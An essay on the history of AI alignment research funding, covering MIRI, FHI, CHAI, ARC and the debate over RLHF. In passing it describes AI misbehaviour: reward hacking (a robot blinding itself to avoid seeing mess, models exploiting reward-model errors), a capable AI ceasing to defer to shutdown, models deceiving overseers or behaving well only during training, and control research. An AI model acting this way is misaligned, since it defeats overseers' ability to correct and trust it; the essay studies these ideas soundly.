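Nearly four-fifths of the outputs are in the first three rows, which are overwhelmingly experimental. One white-box agenda, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, has 44 outputs, about two-thirds as many as all of theory.

These totals can't be compared directly with those from earlier years. The reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and Arb Research explains that "we looked harder and the field has grown". Growth of 20% would have added only about 60 links to the 2024 total, so most of the other 440 probably came from looking harder. The reviewers had added an automated search, with an AI model sorting the results before people checked them, but some errors got through. A commenter from AE Studio, a listed company, pointed out that all three papers under its entry had invented titles, although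 the links led to real work.

The search method also affects which kinds of work appear. Arb Research collected papers on the preprint site arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, along with everything by about 120 known safety researchers. This search could easily miss a useful proof by a mathematician outside that group who didn't use those terms. But the reviewers also went through every post on the Alignment Forum, where theorists often publish. Several of the ten outputs listed for agent foundations are forum posts, which a count limited to journals and conferences would leave out.

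On this list, theorists have more outputs per person than white-box researchers. The eight theory agendas with staff estimates have 55 outputs and between 14 and 73 people, or at least 0.75 outputs per person, while the white-box agendas have at most 0.53. Theorists aren't necessarily more productive, because the reviewers list only some of each agenda's outputs and probably leave out more from the large agendas. But the figures are evidence against the idea that the theorists still in the field have nothing to show. If Wentworth's filter is working, the people with nothing to show have already left and wouldn't be on the list.

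Paper counts also leave out unpublished work. In 2023 the reviewers found "nothing public" that year from the Alignment Research Center's theorists, who were developing a way to reason about neural networks, so their paper count would have been zero. Two years later the same line of work had five listed outputs.

Even with a perfect list, the totals by topic would depend on who chose the topics. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, has a single "value learning" category that covers training on human ratings, inferring people's goals from their behaviour and training a model on written principles. Arb Research spreads these over at least three agendas. The postdoc says their own scheme is probably biased towards familiar areas. A theorist might well divide theory into twenty categories and put all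 of evals into one.

### Hard problems outside theory

The 2025 edition also has some evidence on Wentworth's complaint that researchers avoid the hard part of alignment. Arb Research guesses how hard a version of the problem each agenda is meant to address. In the "average" case, fairly ordinary methods may be enough. In the "worst" case, AIs readily seek power and deceive their overseers. The "pessimistic" case is between the two.

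Of the 668 outputs in agendas with such a rating, 49% are in average-case agendas, 25% in pessimistic ones and 26% in worst-case ones. None of the nine theory agendas is rated average-case and six are rated worst-case, so theorists aim at harder versions of the problem than the field as a whole. But 130 of the 175 worst-case outputs come from outside theory, in areas such as control, reverse-engineering networks and tests for deception.

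If the guesses are right, researchers can study a frightening scenario and still do visible experiments. That counts somewhat against the stronger version of the legibility claim, in which pressure for visible results pulls researchers away from the hardest problems. Wentworth could reply that researchers can aim at the worst case without working on what makes it hard. Control researchers, for example, assume that an AI is dangerous and try to contain it, which might never teach anyone how to build a safe one. The ratings can't settle that disagreement because they describe what an agenda is for, not whether it would work.

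The ratings also cover only agendas that the reviewers found. Arb Research tries to include early or hard-to-understand work, but admits that it mostly fails and captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about. Agendas that never got a first grant are especially likely to be missing. In 2015, for example, the Future of Life Institute turned down about 260 proposals. Its list of winners doesn't show how many of those theorists wrote, so readers can't tell from it whether theory did worse than other work at the first-grant stage, where legibility pressure should matter most.

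## Case histories of conceptual agendas

An agenda can disappear because its own researchers give up on it or because others won't support it. MIRI's leaders gave up on their main line of research in 2020, the year MIRI received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2024 they also dropped MIRI's agent foundations team, and some of its members then struggled to find money for the same work. The 2020 decision looks like researchers abandoning their own agenda, while the team members' later trouble finding money looks more like legibility pressure.

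### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI had begun a second line of research the year before, alongside agent foundations. Its staff wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks, and hoped to find one that people could understand from the start. They tested their ideas by writing software, so MIRI could now use good engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians it had relied on. Soares guessed that most outsiders would think the new work had no practical interest, and that anyone unexcited by MIRI's earlier work on logical induction would be unexcited by this too.

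MIRI's secrecy was partly for safety. An insight about how to aim an AI might also help someone build a more powerful one, and researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought. But Soares also wanted secrecy because he expected faster progress without "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". He said it was hard to appreciate how much attention this took up until you had worked in a closed room for a while. He apologised for his own academic papers. He knew of no AI venue for a paper whose main result was that its authors had become a little less confused, so his papers explained the original confusion badly. This is first-hand evidence that writing for reviewers distorted how MIRI presented its work, and perhaps also how its staff thought.

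MIRI expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, because donors would be less able to tell whether the work deserved support. Soares said drawbacks like this had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. But its largest grant from Open Philanthropy came in 2020, while most of the work was still secret. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) also reports $903,000 that year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and about $1.1 million from other donors.

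MIRI made itself much harder to evaluate and its funding grew, which doesn't fit a simple version of the legibility claim. However, it began keeping its research private only after its work on logical induction had won it a strong review and a large grant. Having done work that outsiders could assess seems to have given MIRI the freedom to work in private. A new group asking for money to do secret research would probably have fared worse.

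### The verdict of 2020

By December 2020 Soares thought the new research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

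MIRI's decision to drop this research passes two of the three tests for whether researchers gave up of their own accord. MIRI still had enough money to skip its winter fundraiser. Its leaders also said that whatever they tried next probably wouldn't resemble the research that was popular elsewhere, so they weren't moving to something more respectable. The decision fails the other test because they couldn't point to particular results that disappointed them. MIRI had kept the research private, so outsiders can't check what went wrong.

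Secrecy may have contributed to the failure. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that he thought this slowed it down significantly. Some of his colleagues at MIRI disagreed. If Demski is right, MIRI avoided the distortions of writing for an audience but also lost the corrections an audience provides.

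The 2020 verdict wasn't about agent foundations, although people sometimes treat it that way. That year Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering. MIRI called these its most interesting public work of the year, but it did not try to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 or 2022.

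A theorist whom MIRI once supported has complained that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every conceptual approach was doomed. That would have hurt theorists whose work MIRI had never tried or judged. It's also a slightly odd conclusion for outsiders to draw, since MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives.

### MIRI turns to policy and drops its theorists

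In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI made this change because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

The second reason for MIRI's change of direction was that outsiders listened to its warnings more than it had expected. In 2023 an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. At a US Senate forum that autumn, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

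MIRI wasn't trying to look respectable. According to MIRI's update, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all with their present intelligence. They would have preferred to make humans smarter first, for example by copying minds onto computers, and let the smarter humans work on alignment. An organisation mainly concerned with pleasing civil servants would probably have left this out.

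Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's longer-term advantage lay in research, and wanted more technical work, ideally with experiments, that would persuade government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies. She was therefore arguing both for keeping research at the centre of MIRI and for making it more legible.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI's leaders had considered giving it a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own donations, but decided to part ways. In a comment on the newsletter that discussed the decision (MIRI, 2024), an employee said the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations" to keep supporting it, though the employee still thought it was good that the work existed. The leaders knew the subject well, and some had helped create it, so unfamiliarity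 is unlikely to explain their judgment.

The departure also provided a rough test of whether association with MIRI had made fundraising harder, because the same people could now ask for money without MIRI's name attached. One commenter thought that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might be more willing to support them. A new organization called AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former staff, but it received only relatively small amounts, and the researchers mostly went back to applying separately.

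By August, Demski had been out of a job for over a month. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly the same research, into when an AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. He opened an account on Patreon, a site for small monthly donations, partly because he would rather get money from people who already valued his work than keep justifying that work in grant applications. One reader pointed out that at his highest suggested donation, then $50 a month, he would need hundreds of supporters to make a salary.

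Losing MIRI's name doesn't seem to have helped the theorists much, at least in the first few months. They had also lost an institution that could vouch for them, which we'd expect to matter if funders couldn't judge the work themselves. But funders had just seen MIRI's leaders, who could judge the work, decide to stop funding it, and they may have agreed with that decision. Part of the programme also stayed at MIRI, which in 2026 still listed two theorists, Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, under research.

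### Ngo, Dai and what went wrong

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI and now works on agent foundations, thinks the field damaged its own ideas by trying to make them acceptable to machine-learning researchers. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, gives the example of "inner misalignment", in which an AI learns goals other than the ones its makers were training it to have. Researchers repackaged the idea as "goal misgeneralization". Ngo thinks the new name wrongly suggests that there is one well-defined correct way to generalise from the training and that the AI missed it.

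Ngo includes himself in the criticism. Translating alignment ideas for machine-learning researchers was more or less the main goal of his best-known paper, and he now values it much less. A conference chair rejected that paper as "too speculative" although the reviewers had liked it. Ngo grants that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise, and that one translated idea, "out-of-context reasoning", led to interesting experiments.

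In Ngo's account, researchers changed how they described their ideas to suit outsiders. The best evidence for legibility pressure would be relabelling like this that also brought in support. Ngo says it was usually laborious and unrewarding, though, so his account doesn't show that the new descriptions brought in much support.

In August 2026 Ngo extended the argument into a history of the field. He blamed Open Philanthropy in particular for letting prestige guide its grants. He pointed out that in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. In his view, MIRI had been right about the importance of advanced AI years before the foundation was, and this should have counted for more than the opinions of AI researchers who didn't yet take the risk seriously.

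Wei Dai replied that Ngo was giving too little weight to how bad people, including those at MIRI, are at strategy and philosophy. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly" AI with a small team and possibly only one philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding this plan. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan by then. Dai cited MIRI's stated plans from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and a former employee's account of MIRI recruiting for a serious push towards advanced AI. Ngo also argued that the plan would in any case fail gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and if MIRI had managed that, it would have understood agency better and been much less confused about strategy.

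Ngo and Dai are partly answering different questions, so both could be right. Ngo is explaining why other groups got most of the money, and Dai is explaining why giving it to MIRI might not have helped. But neither the foundation's caution nor conformity explains why MIRI's research from 2017 onwards failed, since by then MIRI had generous funding and was deliberately ignoring mainstream opinion. Dai's diagnosis fits that failure better, although the research may still have been a long shot worth trying.

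An early contributor to agent foundations was more modest about the field in the same discussion. They came up with the main result in a well-known paper on when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. They don't think the field has much connection to aligning the AIs people are building now, and called it "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. I give this a fair amount of weight because someone who loves the work has little reason to play down its importance.

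Another sceptic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for neat theories. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. This is a good reason not to rule out a theory of intelligence, but it gives a funder no way to tell a subject whose theory hasn't been found yet from one that is too messy to have one. Ngo himself was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in the field, which is some evidence that the case for it can persuade a doubter.

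### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied the largest risks to humanity. It had willing donors, including Open Philanthropy, which awarded it about £13 million in 2018. But the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which administered the institute, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

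Anders Sandberg, who wrote the Future of Humanity Institute's final report, blamed its closure on a clash between a fast-moving research group and a slow bureaucracy. Getting one small grant paid into the institute's account took 308 emails, even after the funder and the university had approved it. He also thought the institute had put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. Oxford said little in public about its reasons, so this is mostly one side's account.

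Reputational damage by association may have played some part by the end. In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, the director, apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, and the university condemned it. But the freeze had begun at least two years earlier, so the controversy can't explain how the conflict started. The institute seems to have been a poor fit with its host, more for administrative reasons than because of its ideas. Much of the research continued elsewhere. The institute's AI governance group, for example, had already left in 2021 to become an independent centre.

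### Assistance games at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is an example of a conceptual idea doing well inside a university. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded it at Berkeley in 2016. He shared MIRI's worry that an AI certain of the wrong goal would resist correction. His group turned that worry into a game theory problem called an assistance game. A person and a robot both score points according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's behavior.

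A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for a person has a reason to let that person switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it lets the person decide, and the person knows whether the plan is good, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so the robot expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

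The robot's reason to defer disappears once it is sure the plan is good. It then gains nothing by asking, and does worse if the person sometimes switches it off by mistake. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI objected that a very capable AI would eventually learn all it could about what people want and then stop deferring to them, even if its initial assumptions about what to learn were wrong.

Open Philanthropy gave CHAI about $5.6 million in 2016, the year the main paper on assistance games appeared, so it must have been betting largely on Russell. Ngo complains that this was ten times what MIRI received, but CHAI's grant covered five years and MIRI's covered one, so CHAI received only a little more than twice as much per year. CHAI also had to pay students, whom its university would train whether or not assistance games worked.

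Assistance games have survived mainly as academic research. AI companies instead adopted RLHF, which also learns what people want from their behaviour but doesn't make the AI account for the chance that it is wrong. Assistance games were also very hard to solve beyond small examples. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant that helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house they had in mind.

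Fit explains well why the agenda found support so easily, because the same concern about AI goals now came with a game, a solution concept and a conference paper. It explains much less about why companies didn't adopt the agenda. The difficulty of the calculations is probably enough to explain that.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its internal workings, without running it. Researchers can now measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem by giving it a few thousand of them, but nobody can calculate the rate from the model's parameters. If ARC could do that, it could also investigate questions that nobody can test safely, such as whether a model tells the truth only while it believes it is in training.

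ARC can measure its success fairly exactly by comparing its estimates with ordinary testing. If a model solves about half the problems, testing it on 10,000 gives an estimate of its success rate with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many problems. ARC conjectures that estimates based on a model's workings can improve faster than this as ARC spends more computing power on them.

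Paul Christiano has returned to lead ARC and, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), presents its work as a backup plan. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Those methods might well all fail together, and he expects any delay in AI development to last months or years, which may be too short to start a new theory from scratch.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

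ARC's donors have been patient. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 in 2022, and that year ARC decided to return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation after the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation collapsed. The following year, Arb Research's reviewers could find nothing public from ARC's theorists. Under the strict annual review in the earlier worked example, the theorists would have lost their funding. They probably kept it because people trusted Christiano for his earlier work, much as HHMI trusted biologists who had already succeeded.

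Christiano makes it fairly easy to see when ARC is failing, and few conceptual agendas have offered their funders anything as definite. ARC has published AlgZoo, a set of very small networks, and he says it can't yet fully explain even the simplest of them. He would give up on a method that didn't scale as well as training does, and he thinks that if the current bet is wrong, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

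It is harder to check whether success would make AI safe. One reader objected that alignment depends on what people want and on the circumstances, which no fact about a model's workings can settle. Christiano partly answered this in a reply to a different question. He said ARC's method would never report that a model was trying to take over, but researchers could use it to estimate how likely an investigation was to find something terrible, and that estimate should jump when the model started trying to take over. He thinks this would provide most of what is needed, though he calls it "far from bulletproof".

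Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of research, but ARC has kept going and expects to grow quickly. Its founder's reputation seems to have made up for the difficulty of evaluating its work. A less well-known theorist with the same two bets might have had much less time to pursue them.

### Borrowing from mathematics and physics

Singular learning theory already had a reputation when alignment researchers adopted it. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it using algebraic geometry to explain how models learn when many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, uses it to study how networks change during training.

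The central formula describes a trade-off. After n examples, an idealised learner prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.12 and a complexity of 10, and a complicated one has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 50. The learner prefers the simple one until 0.02n exceeds 40 log n, which happens at about 20,000 examples, and then it switches. A network might likewise behave one way for most of its training and then change quite suddenly, which is something a safety researcher would like to see coming.

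ILIAD, a conference first held in Berkeley in 2024, brought this group together with physicists and other theorists. Wentworth met many people there who were making progress on hard problems. The newer groups also seem to have avoided some of the damage from MIRI's failures. One commenter on Wentworth's essay agreed with MIRI's leaders that the research they had been funding probably wouldn't lead to much, but thought they were wrong to extend that judgement to singular learning theory. In the August 2026 discussion, another reader listed the theory among the few parts of technical safety that seemed "real", while accepting that nobody could yet use it in practice.

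It is less clear that the standing of the mathematics helped. By Arb Research's estimates, the study of how networks change during training, which includes this work, may have grown a good deal since 2023. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda also builds on an established branch of mathematics, but it has stayed tiny. An obvious difference is that researchers can estimate λ in a real network and run experiments with it. That makes the work easier to do as well as easier for outsiders to judge, so tractability explains the growth about as well as legibility does. With only two agendas to compare, I wouldn't put much weight on either explanation.

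### AI-written proofs

AI systems can now write proofs that software checks line by line, which should help theorists who have trouble finding qualified reviewers. Such proofs would have been useful in 2016, when a reviewer found problems in one of MIRI's proofs and couldn't say whether the result held. But they probably wouldn't have changed the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI, since the funder's main doubt was whether MIRI's theorems would matter even if correct.

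Language models have so far had their clearest effect on how theorists work, and there is little public evidence that funders judge theorists differently. Christiano says language models can do a growing share of ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of it as possible. He is less hopeful about AI's conceptual research, which he thinks may remain "slop" for some time.

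AI may also give experts more claims to check. In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader shared an AI-written summary of some private software that, according to the summary, predicts the behaviour of several AlgZoo networks exactly. Christiano had just said that he didn't think any existing approach could explain these networks. ARC's definition of success is precise enough to determine whether the software meets it, but someone at ARC would still have to get access to the code and spend time reviewing it.

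## Case histories of empirical agendas

Machine-learning researchers mostly took up alignment after someone restated it in the terms of their field. Probably the most influential restatement was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Four of the six were the advisers who judged MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy that year.

### Accidents instead of superintelligence

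*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by mistakes in building a machine-learning system. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The designer left something out of the objective |
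| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone | Asking people about every object costs too much |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | The robot learns by trying things |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory as if it were an office | The robot trained somewhere too different |

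The paper mentions superintelligence mainly to set it aside. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without "extreme scenarios", which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, told Google's readers that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". This approach suited the audience. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview about the paper, recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

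Some of the five problems had been studied before under other names. The paper describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", which MIRI had studied, and says others had discussed a version of the side-effects problem as "low impact agents". It credits MIRI with work on several of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and contrasts this with its own focus on experiments.

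The side-effects problem was still quite philosophical after the translation. An obvious fix is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then it would try to stop everyone else from changing anything too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works badly for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. A third idea is to limit the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how much its actions can determine what happens next. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes has only two settings, so by this measure it counts as a single bit of influence. These puzzles are about as abstract as many of MIRI's, but each of the paper's five main sections ends with experiments that a machine-learning researcher could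 try.

The new version spread quickly. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical" and said some were already being added to Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments. Krakovna's *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016) called the paper a milestone. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) used the five problems as its framework in a different branch of AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to explain safety risks, though it also cited a later survey that defines safety more broadly.

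"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described old problems in new terms, and they then received far more attention. This is one of the closest things in the field's history to the relabelling that would be good evidence for legibility pressure. But the paper also gave researchers problems they could start working on right away, which MIRI's versions mostly hadn't done, and it had Google's name on it. Tractability and a respectable affiliation could each explain much of its success.

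The paper's caution also had a drawback. A reader could accept all five problems without believing that AI might ever threaten humanity, and none of the five is specifically about an AI that realises it is in training and behaves well until training ends. Amodei and colleagues say only that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge".

Even after the paper, existential risk remained awkward to mention inside companies. Somebody who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled, in a comment on an essay by Richard Ngo, that researchers asked about existential risk were supposed to call it science-fiction alarmism and talk about health or climate instead. The rule was to get good publicity or none. The safety team could publish more only after months of internal lobbying, and the resistance came from middle managers rather than the top. This is one person's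 memory, but it is an unusually direct account of a company protecting its reputation by discouraging its own safety team from discussing its worries in public.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, another of the paper's six authors, made a broader case the same year for working on "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built with known methods. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), the essay that drew the DeepMind comment, describes him as arguing against two groups. One thought nobody could do useful alignment work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. The other, which included people at MIRI, thought aligning a prosaic AI was probably infeasible.

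Christiano's answer to the first group was to start by assuming that powerful AI would resemble the machine learning of the day. In the simplest plan, people would judge an AI's actions by how much they liked the likely consequences, and train the AI to act in ways they would rate highly. He expected trouble because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could do sudden, irreversible harm. He hoped to make consequences easier to judge through iterated amplification. A person uses several copies of an AI to answer questions that neither the person nor the AI could answer alone, the next AI learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats.

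The bet on known methods looks very good now. Ngo, one of Christiano's sharper critics, says events have vindicated both the idea of prosaic AI and the prediction that progress would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. The rise of prosaic alignment can therefore be explained without appealing to respectability. A funder who cared only about the truth, and who guessed correctly in 2016 that deep learning would keep working, would have moved money towards prosaic alignment.

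Ngo objects that the argument left out a third possibility. Researchers might use a deep theory of intelligence to align an AI that other people had built without one, which is roughly what he now hopes agent foundations will do. He blames some of the confusion on the name "prosaic alignment". Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but readers could easily think the alignment methods should be prosaic too. If Ngo is right, a sound prediction about technology also discredited theoretical work that it had no bearing on.

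### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first part of Christiano's plan that anyone could build. In its usual form for language models it goes roughly as follows:

1. A model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People say which answers they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those preferences.
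4. The first model trains on a large number of requests, and each adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model turns comparisons into scores with a simple formula. If it scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as well as possible. Human judgement is slow and expensive, but the trained reward model can rate millions of answers that no person will ever read.

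In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the deeper ways it might fail. When he joined OpenAI that year, he considered using a program in place of human judges for the first experiment. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be "more compelling". The wish to persuade an audience therefore shaped RLHF from its first experiment, although the change probably improved the experiment too. The method worked surprisingly well. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, without anyone specifying what a good backflip was.

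Language models came next, and more slowly than Christiano had hoped. A 2017 attempt with an older kind of network didn't look worth scaling up. Geoffrey Irving, who saw RLHF as a route to debate, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language project in 2019. A follow-up on summarising text made the method nearly ready for products. It also measured how pushing a model too hard towards a high score eventually makes its answers worse, because it exploits the reward model's mistakes. Safety researchers had long warned about this problem. Yudkowsky, who rarely praises this kind of work, was pleased that the project's researchers had foreseen the breakdown and measured it.

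Some of the team then began applying the results to products, which led to InstructGPT in 2022. ChatGPT followed that November, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Christiano had left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

### Whether safety arguments served the products

Ngo thinks that safety arguments came to justify almost anything an AI company wanted to do. He includes himself among those who went along with it. His main examples are these:

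| Work | The safety argument | What came of it, by Ngo's account |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI | People need a capable model to discuss human values with | A race to build larger models |
| WebGPT, a model that browses the web, at OpenAI | A model that can look things up will be more honest | Much of ChatGPT's code |
| Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, at DeepMind | Human judgements make a chatbot better aligned | Groundwork for Gemini |
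| A "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant at Anthropic | Researchers should "tackle alignment directly" | The predecessor of Claude |

On the engineering side, Ngo sees very little in the RLHF papers that a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done differently. He also points out that RLHF was supposed to lead to something better, since Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's alignment team, each had a plan for supervising AIs whose work people can't check unaided. Ngo says this next stage more or less never came. He says he knows of only two attempts at more principled research on it at OpenAI, neither of which got very far.

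This part of his account bears most directly on survival, because the programme's first half, which was commercially useful, went into the main chatbots, while its second half, which had no obvious customer, stayed small. Wentworth's imaginary company, which adopts whichever safety theory suits it, would have behaved in much the same way. But the second half was also harder, which would lead to the same result.

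Christiano still stands behind the work on RLHF. He thinks researchers can't make much progress on difficult alignment problems without first building the basic solution and seeing how it fails. Debate and similar methods use the same parts as RLHF. He also says that telling people RLHF won't fix some speculative problem is "uncompelling to most audiences" if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. On this view, building RLHF first would eventually help researchers persuade people to take less visible problems seriously.

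He doesn't think all RLHF research counts as alignment research, and says each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. As for the harm, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who sped up AI most between 2017 and 2020, but not one of the top ten. He thinks it brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Much of the dispute is about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the free chat window mattered more, and that OpenAI could have got a very similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations.

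Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so the extra $10 billion was 2–5% of the total. Christiano was happy to accept that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought each extra dollar would do three to five times as much harm as the average dollar, because more of the extra money would go to companies trying to build general AI.

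Both sides have used weak evidence about RLHF's own contribution. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He assumes OpenAI had trained the larger model on good examples, which would make the comparison a direct test of Christiano's claim. But in the sentence he quotes, OpenAI calls that model only "GPT-3". If it was the ordinary version, the result shows that InstructGPT's training helped, but not how well imitation alone would have done. Another researcher pointed out that the small model had been trained on the preferences of the same people who judged it, and Ngo accepted that this could shrink the effect substantially.

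Habryka and Ngo also cite Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and which they think Microsoft released without RLHF. Habryka based this belief on an informed guess by the writer Gwern. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF, which allows a cleaner comparison. Christiano had seen only modest differences between the two models, though OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

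Christiano's defence also relies on what people in the field call an overhang. If researchers hold back, easy improvements pile up, and someone later makes them all at once, when computers are faster and the systems more dangerous. He would rather training a transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since an expensive project leaves less room for a sudden jump. Ngo replies that safety-minded people have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would be the bottleneck. A commenter defends the original idea, saying the aim was to slow progress during the period when systems are nearly dangerous and safety research is most useful, rather than to delay AI. On that reading, an earlier start on less hardware could still help, unless the early products also attract the money to build more hardware,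 as ChatGPT seems to have done.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on supervising capable AIs, gave the fullest reply to *What just happened?*. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so he would have to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse. But he didn't think Ngo had shown that they had. He argued that today's models reason in text that people can read, mostly avoid the damage they could do, and can help with research that is hard to grade. He also defended starting with simple methods. If researchers had tried debate first and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether debate itself helped or any human feedback would have worked as well.

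Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. He withdrew an accusation that Amodei had refused to hold back an important paper on scaling, after readers showed that OpenAI had kept it private for about six months. When he learned that Yudkowsky had praised the summarisation work, he said this moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

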